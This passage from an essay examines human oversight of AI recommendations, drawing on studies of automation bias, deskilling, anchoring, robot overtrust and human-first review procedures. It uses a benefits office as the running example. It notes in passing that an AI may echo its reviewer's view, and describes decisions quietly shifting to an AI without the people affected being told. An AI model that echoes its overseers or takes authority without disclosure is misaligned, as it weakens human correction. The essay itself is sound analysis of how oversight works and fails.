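When the officer stops checking, the share of cases with an uncaught error falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Claimants are better off and the office saves money, but the officer no longer affects any of the results, so real authority has moved to the AI. If the office tracked only its errors, its oversight would seem to be improving even though the officer had stopped checking.

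The calculation depends on the error rate, which the officer learns mostly by checking. If she stops checking altogether and a later update brings the rate back up to 5 per cent, 50 errors in every 1,000 cases will reach claimants, five times as many as when she was checking the old version.

A random sample is a fairly cheap protection against this. If she checks 100 cases in every 1,000, she has a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one error at the higher rate of 5 per cent, and she should catch about four. At the lower rate, she would catch none about two-thirds of the time. While the AI is working well, the sample costs £1,000 and prevents only about £400 of harm, a net cost of £600. But at the higher rate, 1,000 unchecked cases cost £30,000 more than 1,000 checked ones, so ending one such lapse 1,000 cases sooner would pay for 50 rounds of sampling.

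Some cases also matter more than average. If a mistake on a claim would do £10,000 of harm, checking it still prevents £40 of harm on average at the lower error rate. An officer who stops all checking because the average case isn't worth it therefore skips some cases that are worth checking.

The officer and the public may also value a check differently, because she spends the time on it and the claimant suffers most of the harm from a mistake. If she gives that harm only a tenth of its full weight, checking the old version is worth £4 to her, and she will stop even though the AI is wrong in one case out of 20. Accountability rules are one way to make her give it more weight.

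This explanation fits the finding that people caught nearly everything when they had nothing else to do, because looking then took almost no attention away from other work. It fits less well with the effect of constant reliability, because Parasuraman and colleagues included routines that were constantly unreliable, and a sensible person should have watched those closely. It also fits less well with the behaviour of Skitka's students, who could have checked an instruction by glancing at another part of the same screen.

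People can also give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found with radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. So we can't assume that officers check the right amount, even when they have good reasons to check less.

### When the error is in plain view

Skitka's students may have followed a wrong instruction because they never looked at the gauge. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested what people do when the error is hard to overlook. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was too low in some versions (four correct answers, so a fair mark of 8) and too high in others (one correct answer, so a fair mark of 2). The researchers told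 some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Each teacher then gave the exercise their own mark.

When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points away from the fair mark on average. Teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 0.20 points further away in the raw averages, and 0.30 points further away after adjusting for differences such as subject and county. Goulas and colleagues report the adjusted figure as a 22 per cent larger gap.

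When the mark was too high, the label made no clear difference. The average distance from the fair mark was 1.93 points when the label named a colleague and 1.81 when it named the AI. On its own, this comparison is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for low marks. But a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too high or too low.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that people are less likely to correct mistakes they believe an AI made, but the experiment supports this only for mistakes that hurt the student.

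The AI label also explains only a small part of what went wrong. Teachers' marks still differed greatly from the researchers' when they thought a colleague had given the starting mark, so any starting mark may have pulled them towards it. We can't tell how strongly, because every teacher saw a starting mark and some might have disagreed with the researchers anyway. If the pull is strong, having a teacher review a colleague's marks has much the same weakness as having her review an AI's. Human-first procedures avoid this pull at least for the first mark she records.

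The difference is better supported than Goulas and colleagues' explanation for it. They attribute most of the difference to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions of the exercise. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, and may have been justifying what they had just done.

The extra deference to the harsh AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module based on the experiment, cites separate research by Beck, Eckman and colleagues in which attitudes to AI predicted missed errors better than any demographic trait, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors. Confidence with technology, however, isn't the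 same as a favourable view of AI.

Each teacher marked only one exercise, so the experiment can't show whether teachers would become more or less careful after a year with a real AI grader. The experiment also made checking unusually easy. Real grading involves ambiguous answers and tired teachers, and the researchers acknowledge that these conditions could make teachers defer more or judge more independently.

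An office that plants errors to test its reviewers should still include both overpayments and wrongful refusals. If it plants only overpayments, it might find that its staff catch nearly all of them and never learn that they let wrongful refusals through.

### Does unaided skill decline?

Losing the skill to check also gives the officer less reason to check. So far she has been able to catch 80 per cent of errors when she checked. If she can catch only 20 per cent, a check on the old version of the AI prevents £10 of harm instead of £40, and £10 only just covers the cost of the check.

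The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. A doctor's performance is often measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If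 the fall reflects a real loss of ability, then in about one patient in 17, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

The study was observational, and nobody assigned doctors or patients to AI at random. According to the review, the fall might come from a change in the kinds of patients, the season or an existing trend. If the centres tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate would have fallen even with no loss of skill. The researchers did find a similar fall after adjusting for other factors, but they could adjust only for what somebody had recorded.

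Even a real fall in detection wouldn't necessarily mean that doctors had lost skill. A doctor used to seeing suspicious areas marked on the screen may search less carefully when the marks are missing, but she might recover as soon as someone reminds her that she is working alone. A doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need longer. Researchers could tell these cases apart by removing the AI completely and measuring how quickly detection recovers.

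Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did take it away. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and adenomas are one kind.)

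| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have been from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish estimate of 31 per cent lower is outside that range, but it is also uncertain and could plausibly be from 11 to 47 per cent lower.

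The two studies could both be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors didn't find more polyps with the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it much and lost little when it was removed. They also knew it had been removed, while the Polish doctors were working without AI in centres that still used it routinely. Finally, the Norwegian measure leaves out small growths, so it would not show whether doctors had become worse at finding adenomas under 5 millimetres.

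The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. Every doctor went through the three phases in the same order, with no comparison group that never used AI. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

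The evidence is a reason to measure how well reviewers perform without AI, but it doesn't show that people who use AI normally lose skill. We can't infer much from a few months of colonoscopy about a benefits officer who has accepted an AI's matches for five years. Finding a growth on a moving image is also quite a different skill from applying a rule to a claimant's circumstances.

### Which remedies might work

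The easiest remedy is to tell people to check, but Skitka's second experiment suggests that this does little. She had 48 students fly alone and another 96 fly in pairs, again with an aid that was sometimes wrong. She told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, while a third group also learned about the mistakes people tend to make with automated aids. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

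The students who had learned about typical mistakes followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had heard only that they could verify. That was the only measure that worked. Ordering people to verify made no significant difference, and neither did the word on the screen or a second person. None of the measures reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid gave no alert. (The second person also had a set of multiplication problems to work through, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more.)

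Even after the successful training, people followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions. Training for today's AI may not do better. In a preprint by Puppart and Aru, which *The harsh verdict gets a pass* also cites, a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance.

Goulas and colleagues recommend designing AI tools to signal competence and accountability, so that teachers examine their advice as critically as a colleague's. But their own analysis links higher ratings of the AI's competence and responsibility with leaving harsh marks uncorrected, so a tool that seems more competent might get even less scrutiny.

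An explanation from the AI can help if it makes checking easier. An officer may need ten minutes to find the sentence in a medical report that supports a recommendation, but ten seconds to read it if the AI shows her the page. If she must read three paragraphs of reasoning and then open the file anyway, checking takes longer than it would have without the explanation. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis with the similar conclusion that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, particularly when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the answer.

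An office can also concentrate its checks on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that AI agents recognise when a request is ambiguous and ask a person to verify it. Suppose the new version of the benefits AI makes five errors in 1,000 cases, and four of them are among the 100 cases it flags as uncertain. Checking one of those 100 cases costs £10 and prevents £32 of harm on average, which gives the officer a reason to pay attention again.

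Her attention then depends on how reliably the AI flags cases it may get wrong. She never sees the fifth error, because the AI was confident and wrong. Since the AI selects which cases reach a person, the office still needs to check some of the unflagged cases at random.

Planted errors can make officers more vigilant, which would be welcome here. If an office adds 20 wrong recommendations to every 1,000 cases, officers will come across mistakes about five times as often. But missing a planted error harms nobody, so planted errors alone give an officer no more reason to check. Missing one has to matter to her in some other way, perhaps because her manager goes through the missed ones with her. If she is punished for missing one, she may reject good recommendations to be safe.

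None of this gives officers much practice at deciding a case alone. To provide it, an office could hide the AI's answer on 50 randomly chosen cases in every 1,000 and have officers decide those from the full file. These cases would also serve as a control sample. If officers working alone are wrong 5 per cent of the time and the AI 0.5 per cent, this adds about two errors per 1,000 cases. The office could catch some of them by comparing the officer's answer with the AI's before sending out the decision.

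How much practice people need is uncertain. After their centres introduced AI, the Polish doctors each still did an average of about 11 examinations a month without it. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. More examinations might have helped, but so might better feedback. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually can't tell at the time, so she could keep making the same mistake however many unaided examinations she does. An office that returns cases to its officers should therefore have someone review some of those cases and explain to the officers what they got wrong.

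Reviewers' skills also depend on which cases the AI hands over. A new officer who gets only the cases that are difficult for the AI never learns what an ordinary claim looks like, while experienced staff who get only easy cases lose practice at the work for which the office most needs them. A random selection gives reviewers a mix of ordinary and difficult cases.

The office could start with a small share of returned cases and increase it if unaided accuracy fell. It would have to pool many officers' results to detect a fall. In Poland it took 1,443 examinations to detect a fall of 6 percentage points, and an officer who decides 50 returned cases a year would need almost 30 years to decide that many.

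## People and machines working as a team

One of the main arguments for collaboration is that officers who work through every claim with the AI stay involved in the work all day, as long as they do some of the thinking. If an office instead returns 50 cases in every 1,000 to its officers, they practise deciding alone only on those 50.

Suppose a man with back pain makes a claim, and the AI recommends refusing it. The officer reads his doctor's letter and learns that he can walk to the shop on some days and can't get out of bed on others. She adds this to the case and sees whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, she has learned something about where the tool fails and can object before anyone commits to a decision.

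The same claim could go badly wrong if the officer and the AI worked separately. Suppose the claimant qualifies only under a rule on fluctuating conditions. The officer refuses the claim because she doesn't know the rule, and the AI recommends refusal because it never received the letter. Their answers match, so nobody checks the decision. If they had worked together, she could have shared the letter and the AI could have applied the rule to it.

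*Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, describes this kind of pooling in a study of Danish hospitals. In intensive care, an AI may spot a pattern over time while clinicians contribute the patient's history and symptoms. One radiology department used AI as a second reader and encouraged clinicians to note where they differed from it and discuss the patterns together. The article gives no error rates, so we can't tell whether patients did better. It also describes a form of teamwork, common with triage tools, in which the AI makes the decision and the clinician just passes it on.

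### What airline crews learned about objecting

Airlines train the two pilots in a cockpit to catch each other's mistakes. Regulators call this crew resource management. The main American guidance is the Federal Aviation Administration's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), which the agency still lists as active. The Trinidad and Tobago Civil Aviation Authority's *TAC 010A Crew Resource Management Training* (2023), a circular that draws on it, covers situational awareness, communication, teamwork, task-sharing and decision-making, all within standard operating procedures.

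Several accidents show that sitting side by side isn't enough to make people work as a team. In Houston in 1996, the first officer of a Continental Airlines DC-9 asked to abandon the landing. The captain refused, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer did not challenge him. After the crash, US investigators called for airlines to tell pilots they would face "no negative repercussions" for appropriate questioning, and to have them practise stating concerns clearly.

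Before a 2009 crash, the first officer likewise did not press the captain, who had decided to continue an approach despite a problem with the flaps. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Assert Yourself* reports that investigators then recommended role-play or simulator exercises to teach first officers to voice their concerns assertively and captains to lead in a way that supports this.

Speaking up can still fail. Before First Air Flight 6560 crashed in northern Canada in 2011, a faulty compass gave the crew the wrong heading, while two other navigation systems showed they were off course. According to a wiki article, *Crew resource management*, the first officer tried several times to point this out, but the airline had no standard way to signal such a problem, and the captain dismissed the warnings. Both pilots were also too busy preparing to land to give the problem their full attention.

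In a benefits office, the officer is formally the captain. But if the AI's recommendation stands unless she objects, she is in effect the first officer, and she needs what those first officers lacked. Her office could give her a set phrase that halts a claim until a named colleague has answered her. It could also make objecting a duty, so that she is at fault if she sees contrary evidence and stays silent. Objecting must take no more effort than agreeing, unlike in Poland, where counsellors had to type a justification only when they changed a profile.

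The officer also needs her own evidence. The first officer on Flight 6560 could point to instruments that did not depend on the compass. An officer who has read only the AI's summary has no independent evidence to point to, however assertive her training has made her.

The comparison with cockpits has limits. A captain who hears a clear warning may look at the instruments again, whereas an AI may repeat its answer or abandon it as soon as someone objects. An AI that always gives way isn't checking the officer. Accident reports also describe the occasions when mutual checking failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often crew training prevents a crash.

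### Who plans the work?

Crew training assumes that people want to keep a say in decisions, and Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) expected the same in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. They recruited 24 people around a university campus to assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The robot fetched kits of parts, and the people could fetch kits and build them. Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order, which differed only in who had the power to assign tasks. The robot chose the sequence of tasks in all three.

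| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose her own; the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

The robot saved almost six minutes compared with a participant who assigned everything, and nearly five of those minutes came from planning. Participants might have planned faster with practice, since each assigned the whole team's work only once.

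Participants in Gombolay and colleagues' study were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign the tasks themselves. The researchers had predicted that people would like sharing control best and having none least. One participant said that planning for three workers was a headache. Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

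The researchers then repeated the experiment with a person in the robot's place. He only pretended to plan, because the same software produced the schedule. Participants felt that the human co-leader understood and appreciated them more than the robot did. But the power to assign tasks raised the robot's standing more than the person's.

Everyone knew who was assigning the work, so the handover was open. It was also easy to accept, because the team had a single goal, the software had all the information it needed, and each trial took about 15 minutes. The student-age volunteers also had no job or professional standing to lose. A benefits officer who lets an AI decide a claim, by contrast, may never learn whether it was right. Even so, the experiment suggests that an organisation can't count on people to defend their authority when using it is tedious.

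Some participants proposed a compromise in which the robot assigned tasks and a person could override it if she became bored or overwhelmed. Her role would then again resemble a first officer's.

### A safe distance from a robot

Factories already have rules for keeping people and robots apart. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025, and the specification ISO/TS 15066 covers robots that share a workspace with people. A factory can put a robot behind a fence and stop it whenever someone opens the gate, or leave the space open and use sensors to stop the robot before anyone reaches it.

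The second method needs a minimum distance. Suppose a person could move 0.8 metres towards the robot before it comes to rest. The robot travels 0.1 metres before it reacts and another 0.2 metres while it brakes, and the position measurements could be wrong by 0.1 metres:

0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2 metres

If the person comes within 1.2 metres, the robot must already be stopping. A faster robot or a slower sensor would increase this distance.

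Physical separation protects a worker's body, but it doesn't affect who decides what she does. The robot in the Lego experiment could have stayed 1.2 metres from everyone while assigning every task, and a worker behind a fence can spend her whole shift following a schedule that a machine wrote. Authority is also harder to measure than distance. A sensor can detect a person's position directly, but to detect that authority has passed unnoticed to a machine, an office has to know what the person would have decided alone.

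### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot that, unlike the Lego robot, was not good at its job. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

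All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly, so the true share of people who would follow it after seeing that is probably at least 75 per cent. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and some people still obeyed. Most did not take the safe way out.

Other experiments by the same group of researchers, however, found that a single mistake can greatly reduce people's trust in a robot (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, 2016). Georgia Tech notes that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that under time pressure, people may have come to see the robot as an authority figure. The robot had also been in charge of the visit from the start, and its label implied that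 somebody had approved it for emergencies.

Other people can influence a person's choice more than a robot does. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow a robot or a group of people running to a different exit, and most followed the group. So a colleague who openly disagrees with an AI might make it easier for others to disagree too, but she might also lead them to a wrong decision.

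Wagner, one of the robot researchers, later worked on two experiments without smoke or alarms. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of the images had been marked. They gave an answer, heard a robot's opinion, and answered again before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

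The robot contradicted people at random, and because their first answers were usually right, it was usually wrong when it disagreed. The 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and the 423 in the second did so 67 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72 per cent for first answers to 54 per cent after a disagreement in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second, which is worse than guessing.

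The participants never found out which answers were correct, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. The claim that people who work alongside an AI see where it fails therefore holds only if they learn what happened afterwards or the case contains evidence they can check. The task was also hard by design, and participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Those who were more confident tended to keep their first answers.

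People may be as ready to take advice from a person as from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that was either a robot or a person. They then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. The assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a person. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

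The two rates are almost identical, but with so few cadets the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may simply have reconsidered. Still, after three months of working with the assistant, many cadets kept changing their answers back and forth to match whatever it had said last.

### Do teams beat their best member?

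People who follow useless advice do worse, but most AI advice is much better than random. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. MIT Sloan (2024) calls it the first large-scale analysis of its kind. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons.

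The researchers express each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so they can compare tasks that are scored differently.

| Comparison | Average difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
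| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row means that an average person with AI help scored better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. This figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone.

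So people usually did better with the AI than without it, but on average, whichever of the two was better alone would have done better than the team. The kind of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a benefits officer does when allowing or refusing a claim, and gained 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is well supported.

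In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy and the screen layout the same across different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people alone got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

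Supporters of collaboration hope for results like the bird one. But organisations often buy an AI because it does the job better than their staff, and in those cases teams tended to do worse than the AI alone. A manager who sees that the team is right 69 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent has a reason to tell staff to follow the AI more often. Each such instruction would raise accuracy a little and move more decisions to the AI.

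The average doesn't settle whether teamwork is worthwhile, partly because results varied enormously between experiments. The researchers also determined whether people or the AI did better after the experiments, while an office can't always tell beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few disastrous mistakes may be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no clear difference on average.

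### What accuracy leaves out

We can't tell from a team's score whether the person or the AI was deciding. Suppose two people each judge 100 of those hotel reviews. Alone, each would get 55 right, and the AI would get 73. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, each person will disagree with the AI on about 48 reviews, of which the AI will be right on 33, and both will be right on another 40. Working with the AI, both people get 69 right, but they reach that score in very different ways.

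| | Sceptical reader | Deferential reader |
|---|---|---|
| Switched where the AI was right (33 reviews) | 14 | 29 |
| Switched where the AI was wrong (15 reviews) | 0 | 15 |
| Correct answers in total | 69 | 69 |
| Switch fraction | 29% | 92% |

The sceptical reader still decides most of the disputed reviews and never gives up a correct answer, while the deferential reader lets the AI decide nearly all of them. Vaccaro and colleagues compared accuracy, quality and similar scores, so we can't tell from their analysis which reader is more typical. The experiments by Holbrook and by Tossell are more informative about authority because they recorded what people thought before getting the advice.

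An improvement in accuracy shows at least that some decisions changed. If people's accuracy at identifying birds rose from 81 to 90 per cent, at least nine answers in every 100 must have changed. A team in which the AI had no influence would score the same as a person alone, so an office that wants any benefit from AI advice has to accept that the advice will change some decisions. The benefit depends on whether its staff can tell which answers to change.

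### Experts and a stronger AI

The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, and many used students or online workers. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) tested 11 consultant radiologists with 5 to 20 years' experience. Doctors sometimes inject a contrast agent before a brain scan because it makes some tumours stand out. Each radiologist reviewed 100 patients' scans taken without the agent and predicted whether a tumour would show up with it.

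The researchers gave the AI's prediction to the radiologists. They also reversed the usual roles by giving the radiologists' predictions and confidence ratings to the AI, which then produced its own final answer. Each score below is the average of two rates, how often the reader was right when a tumour stood out and how often the reader was right when none did.

| Who gave the final answer | Score |
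|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist with the AI's help | 0.743 |
| AI alone | 0.824 |
| AI with a radiologist's help | 0.841 |

Eight of the 11 radiologists became more accurate with the AI, one stayed the same and two did slightly worse. They also took 31 seconds per case instead of 46. So working with AI can make experts both more accurate and faster. But the radiologists using the AI still did worse than the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues' results would lead us to expect. Gosciak and colleagues found the same pattern when caseworkers answered hard questions. Good suggestions helped the caseworkers, but they ignored many of them.

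With the AI's help, the radiologists recognised 89 per cent of the tumours that would stand out, compared with 92 per cent for the AI alone. When nothing would stand out, they recognised this only 57 per cent of the time, compared with the AI's 73 per cent. Perhaps they were more willing to accept the AI's warnings than its reassurances.

The radiologists may have helped the AI with these same cases. With their input, it correctly ruled out 78 per cent instead of 73, but missed about one more tumour in every 100. This is the experiment's best evidence that people had something to add to a stronger AI, but it is weak because the overall score rose only slightly and the plausible ranges for the two scores largely overlap. Predicting the effect of a contrast agent is also an unusual task, and radiologists may have more to add in their ordinary work.

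The AI's help also made the radiologists agree with one another more. Their agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of this increase must come from the radiologists being right more often. But if two radiologists rely on the same AI, the second is less likely to catch a mistake the first got from it. Second opinions would then be less valuable to a hospital that relies on them, even if its procedures stayed the same.

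The highest score came from the arrangement in which the AI made the final decision. A hospital could adopt it openly, tell patients that the AI decides with a radiologist's advice, and say who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. If the hospital instead kept the radiologist's signature on the report and told patients that she had made the decision, accuracy would be the same, but the hospital would have handed the decision to the AI without telling them.

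## Having people decide before they see the AI's answer

Hiding the AI's answer on a few cases lets an office see how its officers decide alone. A human-first procedure gives it the same information on every case, and the officer still gets the AI's advice before the decision goes out. For a benefits claim it would work like this:

1. The officer reads the claimant's own documents. The AI's recommendation and its summary of the file stay hidden.
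2. She records a decision and how sure she is, such as "refuse, 70 per cent sure". She can't alter this entry later.
3. The AI's answer appears, with the pages it relied on.
4. She keeps her decision or changes it, and gives a reason either way, so that agreeing with the AI is no less work than disagreeing.

The AI must not see the officer's answer either, because it may repeat her view and she may take that for confirmation. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), some doctors pasted their own three diagnoses into a GPT-4 chatbot along with the case. The chatbot was told to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had answered before the doctor.

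Having people decide first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on online shopping, people read an AI summary and other users' reviews of a product. The summary swayed their ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

An AI's answer doesn't always anchor people more than a colleague's would. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how radiologists reacted when an AI or a colleague gave a wrong first opinion on a scan. Their odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high when the wrong opinion came from the AI.

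### The first experiment with online workers

Psychologists call asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

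In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. A further group had no AI.

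| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: worker found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: worker followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: worker found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's mistakes. They made no clear difference to overall accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that people found the right ingredient on about 67 per cent of those questions, down from 72. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also criticises forcing for reducing reliance on good advice as well as bad.

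We also can't tell how much of the effect came from answering first, because the middle and right-hand columns pool several designs and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing steps. Making people wait 30 seconds may work just as well, though it would leave no record of what they thought.

Forcing may help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both ingredient and replacement) from 2 to 11 per cent in the first group. In the second, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved about equally on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient.

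### Vets who rarely changed their minds

Online workers have little expertise to defend, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists on 40 X-rays of dogs. For each image, the radiologists said which of 33 possible findings were present, and the AI put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60 per cent likely. Eleven saw the AI's ratings from the start, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing them.

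| | AI shown from the start | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |
| Images on which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The first row is less informative than the red triangles, because most of the 33 findings are absent from any one dog and nearly everyone agrees on most answers. A finding that the AI rated 58 per cent likely should look much like one it rated 61 per cent likely, but only the second got a triangle. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the cutoff for a triangle than one just below it. In the human-first group, the gap was 11 points. That group had seldom changed an answer after seeing the triangles,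 so most of its gap presumably reflects real differences between the findings. The triangles may therefore have added about 13 points in the group that saw them from the start.

Anchoring was weaker for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the human-first group reported it. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent.

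The human-first radiologists revised only 5 per cent of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were (94 per cent). When they saw something the AI hadn't flagged, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. If the finding needed immediate care, they wanted one in 9 per cent of such cases, compared with 22 per cent in the other group. The procedure kept real authority with the radiologists, but partly because they paid little attention to the AI's advice. A hospital that wants its staff to learn from the AI would need to do more, perhaps by sending serious disagreements to a colleague.

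On findings where experts usually agree, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 66 per cent in the human-first group and 62 per cent in the other group. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 and 96 per cent. We would expect this pattern if deciding first weakens the AI's influence whether or not the AI is right, but with 19 participants, such small differences could easily be chance.

### Doctors with a chatbot

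Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis could use ordinary references such as PubMed, and scored 75 per cent. Their score rose to 82 per cent after they consulted the chatbot. Doctors who saw the chatbot's analysis first scored 85 per cent, 3 points higher. That difference could be chance, as the plausible range runs from 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 16.

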